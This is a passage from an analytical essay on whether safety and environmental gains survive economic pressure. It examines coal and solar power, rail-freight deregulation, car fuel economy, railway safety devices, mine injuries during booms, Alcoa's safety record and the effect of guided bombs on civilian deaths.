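EIA's 2021 figures give a rough split between coal output lost to plant closures and output lost to running the remaining plants less. Before 2010, coal plants routinely produced 70% or more of what they could have produced running at full power all year. In 2020 they produced 40%, and there was about 30% less capacity. If coal output before the decline is set at 100, closures alone would have cut it to 70, and running the remaining plants less cut it to 40. About half of the fall was therefore reversible in principle, since the remaining plants could have gone back to their old hours. But they reached only about 51% of capacity in 2021, despite very expensive gas. Many were old, and coal was hard to get.

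Bringing back the other half would mean building new plants. When EIA wrote, no new coal plant had opened in the country since 2013, and analysts told Storrow that it was hard to imagine anyone building one. A new plant would take years to build and decades to earn back its construction cost, so its owner would need to believe that gas would stay expensive, and a price spike of a year or two isn't enough reason to believe that.

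But a spike can slow further closures. Gaffney and King report that owners retired only 2.5 gigawatts of ordinary coal capacity in the first 11 months of 2025, compared with 4.5 gigawatts in 2024 and an average of nearly 9 gigawatts a year since 2020. They attribute the slowdown to rising demand and the federal orders. Each plant kept open can run more the next time gas is expensive. Owners still plan to retire 13 gigawatts of coal capacity by the end of 2027.

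Solar output, by contrast, rose 34%, or 75 terawatt-hours, in 2025, the same year that coal recovered. If coal plants had supplied that extra electricity instead, power-sector emissions would have risen by about 127 million tonnes, more than twice the actual increase.

Solar can withstand a fall in gas prices partly because of the merit order, in which grid operators use the plants with the lowest running costs first. A solar farm has no fuel costs, so cheap gas can't displace it once it's built. Panel makers also keep the experience that made panels cheap, whatever happens to the price of gas.

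The number of new solar farms, however, still depends on politics. Developers were rushing to finish projects in 2025 and 2026 before federal tax credits expired, so the boom doesn't show how much they would build without the credits. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects that near-record growth in renewables could continue until 2040, or that additions of clean power could fall to very little in the 2030s while gas plants meet the new demand. Power-sector emissions in 2040 would be 48% below their 2025 level in the first case and 24% below in the second. Emissions would stay below their 2005 level in both cases, but the difference between the two is far larger than any change in emissions caused by the 2025 price spike.

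| What cut emissions | What could reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Running coal plants less | Dearer gas | Days to weeks |
| Closing coal plants | Building new ones, after a long period of dear gas | Years |
| Cheaper solar panels | Tariffs or lost subsidies can slow new building, but existing farms keep running | Years, and only in part |

### Low-sulphur coal

A price advantage that lasted much longer reduced emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, as a side effect. Coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana contains far less sulphur than most coal from Illinois or the Appalachians. It was also cheap to mine. But it lay about a thousand miles from many Midwestern power plants, and the freight often cost more than the coal.

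In 1980 Congress passed the Staggers Rail Act, which gave railways much more freedom to set rates and sign contracts with customers. Congress wanted to rescue a failing industry, not to clean the air. Railways became more efficient, and in 1984 a second railway began hauling coal out of the basin in competition with the first. The price of western coal delivered to the Midwest fell, and power companies found ways to burn this coal in boilers designed for eastern coal.

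Ellerman and Montero (1998), in *The Declining Trend in Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, studied power-plant emissions between 1985 and 1993. In 1990, Congress passed a law to cut these emissions, but its first limits took effect only in 1995. They concluded that emissions fell largely for reasons unrelated to the law, mainly lower rail rates for western coal.

Companies may have switched early because they knew that limits were coming. That could explain some of the fall in emissions after the law passed in 1990, but it explains the fall in the late 1980s less well. The location of the reductions also helps distinguish the two explanations, because cheaper freight made the most difference to plants within economic reach of the western mines, while the limits would eventually affect high-sulphur plants everywhere.

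These findings also weaken one argument for the Porter hypothesis. Porter and van der Linde saw the unexpectedly low price of sulphur permits as evidence that companies innovate when a rule forces them to. But if emissions were already falling because of cheap rail freight, companies needed fewer permits, and the price would have been low even without much innovation.

No government reversed rail deregulation, and western coal kept most of its cost advantage. So this gain lasted, but no serious price reversal tested it. By the time one might have come, the 1990 limits applied.

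Some plant owners had bought low-sulphur coal because of its price and because it helped them meet emissions limits. Once they fitted scrubbers, they could burn high-sulphur coal and still meet the limits, so they went back to buying it from Illinois when it was cheaper. Emissions stayed low because the scrubbers removed the sulphur. Without the limits, the same switch would have put more sulphur into the air.

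Cheap western coal also did not help the climate. It made coal plants cheaper to run, which if anything encouraged companies to burn more coal.

### Cars

With cars, the safer technology stayed in use and kept improving, but buyers took most of the benefit in another form. In *Automobiles on Steroids*, the economist Christopher Knittel (2011) estimated how much more efficient American cars became between 1980 and 2006. He compared models' fuel economy, weight and engine power to estimate how far a car of a given size and power could travel on a gallon in each year.

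He found that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power, but it rose by about 15%. Over the same period, the average new vehicle became 26% heavier and its horsepower roughly doubled. Buyers also moved from ordinary cars to light trucks, a category that includes most pickups and sport utility vehicles.

In round numbers, the average new vehicle's fuel economy rose from 23 miles per gallon to 27, when it could have reached 37. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would use about 522 gallons at 23 miles per gallon, 444 at 27 and 324 at 37. The rise to 27 would have saved that driver 78 gallons a year out of a possible 198.

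Petrol was about 30% cheaper in 2004 than in 1980 after inflation, so drivers had less reason to value fuel economy. The federal fuel economy standard for cars also barely changed from the mid-1980s until 2010, and the standard for light trucks was looser. Carmakers that could already meet the standards used the extra efficiency to offer faster, larger vehicles.

Carmakers used up most of the fuel saving in the design of the car, before it could reach the driver, so this is not a rebound. Unlike the lower emissions from natural gas, the fuel saving can be separated from the technology that makes it possible, because an engine that gets more work out of each gallon can either save fuel or move a heavier car faster.

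We can't tell from Knittel's study how much of this shift cheap fuel caused. Incomes were rising too, and buyers may have wanted bigger cars whatever petrol cost. But fuel economy improved after 2004, as fuel became more expensive for much of the following decade and the government tightened its standards. By 2023, on EPA's measure of real-world driving, new vehicles went about 40% further on a gallon than in 2004, even though they had become more powerful. Because fuel prices and standards rose together, it is hard to say which contributed more.

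The latest figures are mildly encouraging. The EIA found that petrol emissions fell by 1% in 2025 even though Americans drove more, and that most of the improvement in fuel economy came from better conventional vehicles. Gaffney and King report that sales of ordinary hybrids grew by 25% and made up 12% of the market. Sales of battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars dropped sharply in the last quarter of the year, after the federal tax credits expired.

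Emissions from cars rise and fall more slowly than emissions from power plants. A carmaker can redesign a model in a few years, but people keep driving the old ones for a decade or more. A buyer who chose a large car when petrol was cheap can't make it lighter when the price rises. In its September forecast, EIA expected the average American price of petrol to rise from $3.10 a gallon in 2025 to $3.84 in 2026, and most drivers faced that increase in the car they already owned.

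### What would settle the rest

The fragility view correctly predicts what power companies do when gas becomes expensive, but it overstates how much of the decline since 2005 they can undo. The rebounds of 2021 and 2025 undid about 12% and 6% of it. Higher gas prices caused only part of each rebound, and in 2025 they probably undid 3 to 4% of the decline. The first rebound was temporary and the second is fading. The self-interest view predicted the recovery better than expected, since coal use began to fall before gas prices had returned to their old level. It is less accurate for cars, because carmakers used most of the benefit of efficient technology for something else, even though the technology paid for itself.

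Both price rises were short, though. Ten years of expensive gas would be a harder test, because it would give owners a reason to refurbish old coal plants instead of closing them. Growing exports could keep gas expensive that long. American capacity to export liquefied gas is on track to double by 2029, according to Spector in *US carbon emissions rose in 2025 as coal produced more power*, and foreign buyers would then compete with power plants for more of the supply. But EIA forecasts that power plants will pay 19% less for gas in 2027. If gas does stay expensive, spending on old coal plants will be a better sign of a lasting reversal than a single year's coal output.

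Prices alone may not eliminate coal power. Econofact, a publication on economic policy, cites government projections made before Trump's second term. They showed coal generation falling almost to zero by 2032 under carbon limits that the EPA has since largely repealed. Without those limits, it would have levelled off until at least 2050 at about 200 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the 2025 figure, and emitted around 200 million tonnes of CO2 annually. Electricity demand has grown faster than forecasters then expected, so coal generation may level off at a higher amount.

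Solar construction after the tax credits expire should show whether low panel prices are enough to keep developers building without the subsidy. EIA expects petrol to fall to $3.35 a gallon in 2027, and the federal greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles no longer apply, though the courts could restore them. If new cars then become heavier and more powerful while their fuel economy stalls, Knittel's pattern will have returned.

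## Does safety that pays survive pressure to produce? Mines, railways and factories

Coal displaced gas, the safer fuel, in American power stations when gas became expensive. In mines and factories, the safer option can become more expensive even if its own price stays the same. Miners produce nothing while they are in safety training, so the training costs the company more when the price of its output rises. If safety that pays is the most durable kind, it should survive periods of high production.

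### Couplers and brakes

In the 1880s, American brakemen joined freight cars by stepping between them to guide a link and drop a pin through it. They slowed trains by turning hand brakes on top of the moving cars. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that in 1893 accidents injured one in nine trainmen and killed one in 115. Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties.

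Better equipment already existed. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake used compressed air to hold the brakes off, so an engineer could stop the whole train by letting the air out. If the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes came on. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that worked like two hooked hands and locked when the cars met. The historian Mark Aldrich says this kind of equipment made railways more productive as well as safer.

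Railways soon fitted both devices to passenger cars, but not to most freight cars. By 1889, 95% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with fewer than 8% of freight cars (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*). One line fitted Janney's coupler to 152 passenger cars within four years but to none of its 5,000 freight cars.

The main difference was that passenger cars mostly stayed on their own railway, while freight cars travelled over many companies' lines. An automatic coupler is little use if the next car has a link and pin. An air brake works only if every car between it and the locomotive can pass the air along. If cars join up in random order, the benefit of equipping one more car depends heavily on what other companies have done:

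| Share of cars equipped | Couplings that join two equipped cars | Average unbroken run of air-braked cars behind the locomotive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 90% | 81% | 9 |

Crews could improve on these figures by sorting the cars, but that took time. A company that equipped its freight cars early would therefore pay the full cost and get almost none of the benefit. Porter and van der Linde gave this coordination problem as one reason companies pass up profitable changes. Several western railways did adopt air brakes for freight early, which supports this explanation because they had common owners and could act together.

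Another obstacle was that railways could not agree on a coupler, with more than 4,000 patented by 1887. On long freight trains, early air brakes also took hold at the front well before the rear, sending violent shocks through the cars, a problem Westinghouse solved only in 1887. Re-equipping the cars to prevent injuries would also have cost a fortune, while "finding replacement trainmen cost less," according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*.

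The savings may also have been smaller than Aldrich's account suggests. Usselman cites the economist Albert Fishlow, who found that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did and thought the railways had been rational to wait. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not know how much the brakes would save.

By 1888 the industry had a recommended coupler standard, and the makers of Janney's coupler had given up part of their patent so that rivals could make compatible ones. Still, less than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers. Invention & Technology says that "apparently everybody was waiting for everyone else to act."

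The Safety Appliance Act of 1893, passed "to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads," ended the delay by requiring automatic couplers on all cars in interstate traffic from 1898, and enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control its speed. Each violation carried a $100 fine. The law also let a railway that had fitted enough brakes refuse other lines' cars if their brakes would not work with its own, so a company that delayed could lose traffic as well as pay fines.

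The railways missed the deadline. By mid-1898 only 68% of cars had safety couplers, and regulators extended the deadline to August 1900. Many companies blamed the depression of the mid-1890s, which had left them short of money for air brakes.

McDonald gives the number of trainmen and of coupling casualties for each year. The rates work out as follows:

| Year | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
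|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1897 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 1902 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1904 | 1.1 | 14 |
| 1908 | 0.7 | 11 |

The equipment explains only part of the fall. Coupling deaths dropped from 310 to 181 in the first year, probably in part because the depression reduced traffic. But the injury rate kept falling after trade recovered, and it never came close to its old level again. A busy yard manager couldn't save time by leaving out the couplers, because a railway can't couple a train without them.

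Other railway work had no such protection. Aldrich's figures show that deaths from coupling and braking fell from 3.6 per 1,000 trainmen in 1895, a year of economic depression, to 2.8 in 1901. Deaths from all other causes rose from 2.8 to 4.5 per 1,000, so the total rose.

### A price on injuries

Outside the railways, American employers had little financial reason to prevent accidents. An injured worker had to sue, and the employer could usually win by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had suffered from a fellow worker's mistake. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half the families of workers killed on the job received anything.

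Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with workers' compensation, which required employers to pay a fixed rate for nearly every workplace injury, whoever was at fault. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) calculate what a family received for a death under New Jersey's 1911 law. If the man had earned the national average wage of $14.83 a week, his family received 45% of it for up to 300 weeks. These payments were worth $1,840 at the time of his death, or two and a half years' earnings. Under the old system, families could expect about half a year's earnings on average, counting those who got nothing. New Jersey's law thus raised *w* in the switching rule roughly fivefold for a death.

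According to Aldrich, these laws and stricter liability on the railways started the long decline in American work injuries. Large companies put guards on machines, hired safety engineers and founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned. In steel, the death rate fell by two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39, and the injury rate by almost three-quarters. But lower staff turnover and better factory lighting also helped. Small companies paid about the same insurance premium however many workers they injured, so the laws gave them little reason to change.

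The laws had different effects in different industries. A study by James Chelius, discussed by Fishback and Kantor, found that compensation laws reduced deaths from machinery. A later reanalysis found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, Fishback found that death rates were 28% higher when a compensation law was in force, after allowing for coal prices, mining regulations, strikes and the number of days the mines were open.

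Fishback and Kantor's explanation is about who could prevent the accidents. American companies dug coal from separate underground rooms, often far apart, and paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost income. Knowing that he or his family would receive compensation gave him somewhat less reason to stop, an effect economists call moral hazard. The company could have hired supervisors to check on him, but a foreman might spend a whole day walking to 60 miners, and coal companies found it cheaper to pay for the extra deaths than to prevent them. In a factory, a foreman could see 60 workers in two hours, and a guard on a machine protected all of them even when he was away.

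Better reporting could account for some of the rise in coal deaths. Even so, the result suggests that putting a price on harm is not always enough. It works where the people who pay can prevent the harm cheaply. Miners could not rely on regulation to protect them either. In separate work on safety laws, Fishback found that large coal employers limited the scope of the rules, weakened them, and pressed for ones that inspectors would enforce against workers rather than managers.

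Compensation laws also didn't stop safety from getting worse in booms. The injury rate in American manufacturing rose from 14.9 per million hours worked in 1939 to 18.6 in 1945, when factories were working flat out for the war. It was back to 14.7 by 1950. It rose again in the boom of the 1960s, from 12.0 to 15.2.

### What happens when metal prices rise

Figures like these can't show that high demand causes injuries, because wars and booms change many other things at the same time. Charles and colleagues addressed this problem in metal mining by using changes in metal prices. World markets set the prices of gold, copper and other metals, and no American mine is big enough to move them. The prices also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to safety. When the Soviet Union broke up, for instance, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad to raise hard currency, which lowered the price of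 aluminium but hardly affected the prices of other metals.

Price changes therefore work much like an experiment that assigns booms to mines at random. The researchers matched quarterly prices for 16 metal commodities between 1983 and 2015 to the injuries that each mine must report to the government and to the results of routine safety inspections. They compared each mine with itself a year earlier and allowed for anything that affected all mines in the same year.

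After a 1% rise in the price of its metal, the average mine:

- employed 0.23% more people, who worked 0.33% more hours in total
- had 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker
- committed 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules.

The injury figure already allows for the extra hours, so each hour of work became more dangerous. Several checks support the result. Serious injuries, which are hard to hide, also rose. Injuries increased most among new recruits, but they also increased among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months. Future prices had no effect on current injuries, as we would expect if prices were the cause. Few of these miners were paid by the ton, so the explanation for the coal deaths of the 1910s doesn't apply here. Violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the operator also increased, which suggests that managers were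 more responsible than workers.

Charles and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the result could have gone either way. The company chooses how much to produce and how much safety equipment to use so as to maximise

*pq* − *κA* − *RE*

Here *p* is the price of the metal and *q* is output. *A* is the number of accidents and *κ* is what each one costs the company in compensation, higher wages and bad publicity. *E* is the amount of safety equipment and *R* is the cost of financing each unit of it. Training also prevents accidents, but it takes time away from production, so the company does less training when output rises.

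A higher price has two opposing effects on accidents. It raises them by making each hour of production more valuable, so the company digs more, enters riskier ground and cuts back on training. Economists call the production a company gives up to be safe the opportunity cost of safety. But a higher price also reduces accidents by improving the company's finances. The company can borrow more cheaply, so *R* falls and it buys more equipment.

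Suppose a day of training costs a company 100 in lost metal and saves it 110 in expected accident costs, so the company provides it. If the price of metal then rises by 20%, the lost metal is worth 120 and the company cancels the training, although neither the training nor the accidents have changed. Under the switching rule, the safe method has become the more expensive one. Compensation payments and fines don't rise with the price of gold, so they deter least when mines are busiest. Charles and colleagues suggest that regulators might vary the severity of enforcement with demand.

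The overall result shows that the value of production usually affects safety more than easier finances do. To isolate the effect of finances, the researchers looked at companies whose mines produce different metals. If a company has a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the silver price gives it more cash to spend at both, but an hour of gold mining is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the price of the other mines' metals reduced a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. The prices of randomly chosen metals the company didn't produce had no effect.

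More money therefore makes mines safer if the reward for production stays the same. The effect of a mine's own price in the same sample was more than five times as large, though the comparison is rough because a parent company may pass on only part of the extra cash. The own-price effect was about twice as large in companies with several mines as in companies with only one. This fits the model, because companies with several mines already have another source of cash, so extra cash improves their safety less.

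These findings count against the expectation that small shocks change little as long as safety still pays. In a boom, mines kept their safety programmes but did a bit less of everything. A manager makes hundreds of small choices about maintenance, rest and training, rather than the single choice between a safe method and a harmful one that economists sometimes describe, as in the switching rule. Some of the safe choices are always close to the point where they stop saving money, so even a small price rise changes a few of them.

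But the erosion is limited. If the estimate holds for large changes, a doubling of the metal price would raise the injury rate by about 11%. By Aldrich's figures, the death rate in American mining fell by about 97% over the twentieth century. Deaths and injuries are different measures, but a boom of that size would undo only a small part of the long improvement. The method also assumes that injuries fall again when prices do.

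### Short of money, or just short of a target

Companies in financial trouble may also cut back on safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise with a company's debt and fall when it receives extra cash. One safety improvement it mentions is replacing steel hoisting cables with synthetic ones, which cost more but recoil less if they snap. A company that can't borrow may keep its steel cables even if synthetic ones would pay for themselves.

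American freight railways may be a much larger example. The Staggers Act of 1980 let railways drop unprofitable services. Accidents on the major freight railways fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, even though their trains travelled twice as far. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours deregulation, attributes most of the improvement to the return of normal market incentives to maintain track and equipment, and thinks safety regulation helped mainly before 1980. Technology also improved over those 35 years, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from market incentives.

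Companies can also face financial pressure from stock analysts' profit forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at companies whose profits just met these forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers who are slightly short of a target can reach it by speeding up work or postponing maintenance, while those far short can't and those well ahead don't need to. The link was stronger where a company's workers' compensation premiums depended less on its injury record, which suggests that charging companies more for injuries restrains managers under pressure.

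BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a similar pattern at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal. For every 10% that results were above or below the goal, an accident was 7% less likely. This can be consistent with Rose's finding that weak airlines are more dangerous, because Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while the later study measured how far it was from its own goal, and an airline with low profits can still be close to its goal.

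These studies suggest that managers often think less far ahead than the self-interest view implies, since that view tends to treat a company as a single decision-maker that weighs all its costs. A manager who skips an inspection today will probably make this quarter's target, even though a serious accident next year may cost the company far more than it saves by skipping the inspection.

Managers sometimes even undo safety measures the company has already paid for. McWane, an American maker of iron pipe, had more than 400 safety violations. The Boston Fed's *Accidents Will Happen* reports that managers at its plants kept broken machines in use and staff worked 16-hour shifts without breaks. Someone also removed safety guards to make the machines run faster. This was possible because a machine can run without its guard, whereas a train can't run without its couplers.

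### Inspections and disasters

Outside pressure, such as government inspections, might restore safety that pressure to produce has worn down. Inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint, which makes it hard to tell what the visit achieved. But California's safety regulator chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared companies that received a random inspection with similar companies that didn't. The inspected companies went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The study found no sign that the inspections reduced sales, jobs or the companies' chances of survival.

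That is good evidence that many companies had cheap improvements available and hadn't made them. It also weakens the claim that safety needs no inspectors when it saves money. The 9.4% effect is similar in size to the opposite effect that a doubling of metal prices would have. If results from Californian firms carry over to mines, regular inspections might therefore roughly cancel the effect of a strong boom.

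A disaster puts much more pressure on nearby companies. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied other coal mines in the same state after a mine disaster. In the second year, these mines' accident rates were 18 to 80% lower, depending on the type of accident and the estimate, and their productivity was 11% lower. There was some evidence that they employed more managers.

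These mines could have operated more safely all along, but only by producing less. Using standard estimates of what a life and an injury are worth, the researchers calculate that the lost output cost 2.51 times as much as the extra safety was worth. By that estimate, the extra safety did not pay even for society as a whole, though valuing a miner's life three times as high would reverse the conclusion. Either way, mine owners would have a strong reason to relax safety once the pressure eased.

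The two studies are compatible if the first safety improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. Inspectors find problems that are cheap to fix, such as a missing guard or a blocked exit. After a disaster, a mine may go further and slow production, which is more expensive.

Public pressure can also produce lasting rules. Explosions in American coal mines killed 276 men in 1940, and federal inspection began the following year. The rise in injuries during the 1960s boom helped persuade Congress to create the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970. In both cases the government acted because safety had visibly failed, whereas on the stepping-stone view governments pass rules when safety has become cheap.

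### Alcoa after O'Neill

All of these companies treated safety as one cost among others. Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the American aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, tried to separate safety from cost. He told investors at his first meeting with them that worker safety would be his priority and that he wanted no injuries at all. By his later account, he also told the finance staff that he would fire anyone who calculated how much money safety was saving. He thought workers would stop believing in the goal if it looked like a way to cut costs.

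He backed this up by requiring managers to report injuries up the company quickly and say what they would change. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive after fumes made workers ill at a plant in Mexico and the local managers dealt with the problem without telling headquarters.

In 1987 Alcoa had 1.86 lost-workday injuries per 100 workers, already well below the national average. By 2000 the rate was about 0.2. Profits rose to a record over the same period, so people who say that safety pays often cite Alcoa.

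Alcoa is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Writers picked it because it did well, and we don't hear about companies that put safety first and went bankrupt. O'Neill also changed much else about the business. Because Alcoa prospered, we can't tell from its profits what he would have done if safety had lost the company money for years. The dismissal in 1996 is more informative, since he gave up a successful manager over an incident that had little effect on earnings.

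The years after O'Neill's tenure are a better test of durability. He stepped down as chief executive in 1999 and left the company at the end of 2000 to become US Treasury secretary. By 2012 the rate of lost-workday injuries was just over 0.1, lower than when he left, which suggests that the gain did not depend on his personal conviction. In between, the price of aluminium roughly doubled and then collapsed, so Alcoa's managers went through both a boom and a shortage of cash.

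His successor, Alain Belda, had spent his career at Alcoa and kept the reporting system, so the company had not handed it to a hostile leader. Lost-workday figures are also easier to influence than death counts, because a company can give an injured worker light duties instead of time off. Still, a norm that began with one man lasted at least 12 years after he left. By then managers at every level had built careers on meeting it, and those who let injuries rise at their plants would have had to explain why to headquarters.

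## Does a more accurate weapon spare civilians? Guided bombs

Alcoa's injury rate stayed low after Paul O'Neill left. The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm fared much worse when its leadership changed in 2025, but American forces kept using guided weapons, which they had bought for other reasons. If guided weapons spare civilians, a safety gain that came as a side effect has outlasted one that was intended. But accuracy may also lead commanders to bomb places they would once have left alone.

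### Fewer bombs and fewer aircraft

Airmen measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the bombs land. The air force historian Richard Hallion, in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, gives the number of 2,000-pound bombs needed for a 90% chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet from medium altitude:

| War | CEP in feet | Bombs | Aircraft |
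|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 | 176 | 44 |

These figures are all for unguided bombs, so the improvement came from better aircraft and bombsights. Bombs scatter over an area, so the number needed is roughly proportional to the square of the CEP. Between Korea and Vietnam, the CEP fell by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs needed fell by a factor of 6.25.

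Even 44 aircraft are a lot to risk over one small target. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, traces the US Air Force's interest in laser guidance to the early 1960s, when it feared losing too many planes and crews to Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in repeated attacks. In the system it developed, one aircraft pointed a laser at the target, and a sensor on the bomb guided it towards the reflected light. More than half of the 76 bombs in the first combat trial, in 1968, scored direct hits. By comparison, when pilots dive-bombed heavily defended targets in North Vietnam with unguided bombs, half the bombs landed within 500 feet of the target.

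The Thanh Hoa bridge, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, carried most of the supplies that North Vietnam sent south from the capital. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against it. The United States lost 11 aircraft without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, 14 fighters attacked the bridge with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 smaller unguided ones, and knocked one end off its support. No trains crossed for the rest of the year, although the North Vietnamese soon got trucks across again and American aircraft had to attack it again.

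Despite this success, and although guided bombs protected its own crews, the Air Force neglected them for most of the next two decades. Watts gives several reasons. Lasers don't work through cloud, and the Air Force expected to fight its next war in cloudy Europe. The new F-16 fighter had a computer that dropped unguided bombs very accurately in training. Pilots also owed much of their standing to their skill at dive-bombing, which guided bombs made less important.

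The defence scholar Amos Fox, a critic of precision warfare, cites an estimate that each tonne of guided munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War replaced 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones and saved 40 tonnes of fuel. By his figures, guided weapons made up about 8% of the munitions that the American-led coalition used in that war, and their share rose to 29% in Kosovo in 1999, 60% in Afghanistan in 2001 and 68% in Iraq in 2003. A satellite-guided bomb that works in any weather came into use in 1999. By 2007 a complete one cost about $33,000, little more than the cheaper laser-guided bombs.

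Civilians gained from this too, because a bomb that hits a bridge doesn't hit the village beside it. The Air Force was paying for fewer misses, so it couldn't get the saving without this benefit.

### Targets that used to be off limits

The offset view predicts that commanders will use a more accurate weapon more often, and Watts describes a case from 1972. Rules meant to limit civilian casualties and damage to infrastructure had put some North Vietnamese targets off limits, and laser-guided bombs made it possible to attack them. On 10 June, American aircraft destroyed the three generators of the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant without breaching the earth dam beneath them.

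Opening up such targets can raise total deaths even as each strike becomes safer. Suppose there are ten targets in open country and ten near homes. An unguided attack kills 2 civilians in open country and 20 near homes, and a guided attack kills a tenth as many in each place.

| Policy | Deaths in open country | Deaths near homes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bombs, targets near homes off limits | 20 | 0 | 20 |
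| Guided bombs, all targets allowed | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Unguided bombs, all targets allowed | 20 | 200 | 220 |

By the break-even rule, if each strike is ten times safer, it would take ten times as many strikes to cancel the gain. Here the number of strikes only doubles, but the new targets are in places where any attack kills more people.

Whether guided bombs reduced civilian deaths depends on what commanders would have done without them. Guided bombs add two deaths if commanders would otherwise have spared the targets near homes, but save 198 lives if commanders would have bombed those targets anyway. So guided bombs are most likely to increase deaths where there is a strong norm against killing civilians, because the norm had kept those targets off the list.

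Hallion's history suggests that this norm had become much stronger by the 1990s. In the Second World War, he writes, a single air raid could kill tens of thousands of people with little moral outcry. In 1991 the coalition's leaders would not have accepted bombing on that scale, but they were comfortable with strikes in the middle of major cities once they trusted the weapons' accuracy. He counts this freedom to attack closer to civilians as an advantage.

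The norm still had some effect after the bombing began. When an attack with guided bombs on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad killed several hundred people sheltering there, the political reaction stopped the strategic bombing of the city for ten days.

### The precision paradox

Fox argues that civilian deaths are high because accurate strikes often fail to achieve their purpose, so the attacker strikes again. He calls this the precision paradox. It arises only when the first strike hits its target but doesn't have the intended effect.

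His main example is the battle for Mosul, which American, Iraqi and allied forces retook from the Islamic State between October 2016 and July 2017. Islamic State fighters dug tunnels between buildings. When a bomb hit their building, the survivors moved to another one nearby, and the coalition bombed that too. The fighters also used residents as human shields. Coalition aircraft also bombed unimportant objects to encourage hesitant Iraqi troops to advance, which soldiers called "morale strikes".

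The battle destroyed more than 40,000 homes. Fox reports that the Pentagon's estimates of civilian deaths range from 320 to 1,400, while several non-governmental organisations estimate 10,000 to 11,000. He acknowledges that public information doesn't show how much of the harm each side caused.

In Raqqa, the Islamic State's Syrian stronghold, the United States relied on local allies for most of the ground fighting and supported them with guided weapons. Fox quotes the think tank RAND, which concluded that keeping so few American troops on the ground had shifted risk from those troops to the city's civilians. Guided weapons made it easier to commit so few troops, much as safer cars might encourage drivers to speed and endanger pedestrians.

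Fox goes further and says that campaigns with guided weapons are about as destructive as campaigns with unguided ones. He has no direct evidence for this, and he concedes that nobody can rerun Mosul with unguided bombs to compare. But hitting the same buildings with unguided bombs would have taken many more bombs, and most of the extra ones would have hit something else. That seems unlikely to have killed fewer people.

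The paradox helps explain why guided campaigns kill more civilians than their advocates promise. The best comparison for Raqqa may be a ground assault with more American soldiers and fewer bombs, which might have killed fewer civilians and more Americans.

Accuracy also does not protect civilians from an attacker who wants to hit them. Fox lists Russian strikes in 2022 on a maternity hospital in Mariupol, a railway station in Kramatorsk and a shopping centre in Kremenchuk, and sees little difference in how Russia uses guided and unguided weapons.

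### Moyn on humane war

The historian Samuel Moyn applies a similar argument to whole wars. In *Humane* (2021), he argues that the United States made its wars less brutal after 2001, by attending more closely to the laws of war and later by using drones, and that this made them easier to continue. Americans argued much more about torture and civilian casualties than about whether their country should be fighting. Moyn takes the worry from Leo Tolstoy, who feared that making war less cruel would make people more willing to wage it.

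Moyn argues that fewer deaths per strike or per year can go with more years of war, though he doesn't want armies to become more brutal again. He doubts that the United States would have kept attacking so many targets for so long if the results had been bloodier, so the reply that unguided bombs would have killed more people at the same targets doesn't fully answer him.

The Vietnam War is evidence against Moyn's argument. American aircraft delivered more than 8 million tons of munitions in Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1973, and by Watts's estimate laser-guided bombs made up at most a third of 1% of that. The war was extremely brutal and still lasted for years. Moyn's defenders can answer that its brutality helped turn Americans against it, especially after they learned in 1969 of the My Lai massacre. But the United States was also conscripting young men and losing tens of thousands of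 soldiers, either of which could explain the opposition.

His argument is most convincing for drone strikes in countries such as Yemen, where the United States probably would not have sent an army or bombed whole towns if it had no drones. It is weaker for Mosul, which the Iraqi government was determined to retake in any case.

### Unguided bombs in Gaza

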